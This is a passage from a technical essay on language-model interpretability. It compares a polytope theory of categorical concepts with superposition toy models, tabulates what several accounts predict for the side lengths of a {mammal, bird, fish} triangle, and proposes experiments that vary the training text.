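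Packing three features into two dimensions helps a network only if the features are rarely active together. If the three feature vectors have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart, any two have an inner product of −0.5. When only the first feature is active, the network computes 1 for it and −0.5 for each of the others. Its last operation replaces negative numbers with zero, so the output is exactly right. When the first two features are active together, it computes 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so its output for each active feature is half what it should be.

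Park and colleagues remark that their work "can be viewed in part as giving an explanation for this phenomenon", but their polytopes resemble those of Elhage and colleagues less than the shared term suggests. The corners of Park and colleagues' polytope for {mammal, bird, fish} are values of one variable, and a word normally has just one of them. The corners of Elhage and colleagues' polytopes are separate features that can be active at the same time.

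If three features can vary freely, they are causally separable in Park and colleagues' sense, and their vectors should be perpendicular. Three nonzero vectors in a plane can't be mutually perpendicular under any inner product, so the toy triangle violates the condition on which the 2024 theory rests. A pentagon also isn't a simplex. The 2024 theory's proofs depend on a softmax, which the toy network doesn't use.

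The remark is closer to correct in the extreme case where features are so sparse that two are almost never active together. The list then behaves like a single variable that records which feature is present, if any, and the triangle is a simplex of values. But the toy network's triangle is centred on the origin, which represents "no feature active", so its three vectors add up to zero, while the triangle in Park and colleagues' theory lies away from the origin. Both shapes arise because mutually exclusive alternatives are easy to keep apart, but the theory is meant to prove more than that.

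### Measuring the sides

Since every account allows a triangle, the informative measurement is how long its sides are and what they depend on.

| Account | Sides of {mammal, bird, fish} |
|---|---|
| separate steering | any lengths |
| words that occur together | shorter between classes whose words appear near each other more often |
| words that fit the same contexts | shorter between classes whose words can replace one another |
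| complete neural collapse | equal for classes of equal size, and no shorter than between unrelated lists |
| packing of sparse features | equal if the features are equally common and important, with the vectors pointing away from one another |

Sibling concepts in Gemma have clearly positive cosine similarity, as one would expect if their words appear in similar contexts. Collapse would make the similarity almost exactly zero, and packing of mutually exclusive features would make it negative, unless a separate "animal" feature added a shared component.

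The next step would be to check the corners with held-out words, then compare the side lengths with counts from text for classes at the same WordNet distance. This would require counting both how often words from two classes appear near each other and how often they follow the same context. Repeating the measurement during training, with the two-table comparison that Zhao and colleagues used, would show whether the sides start out unequal and then become more equal, as collapse predicts.

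Changing the training text would be a more decisive test than measuring correlations with it. One could train two small models on the same corpus, except that in one copy bird words and fish words appear in each other's sentences more often. If the side between bird and fish is shorter in the model trained on that copy, and the other two sides are the same in both models, then text statistics determine the shape. The steering account gives no reason to expect this difference, because a writer can still choose freely between a bird and a fish in the edited text.
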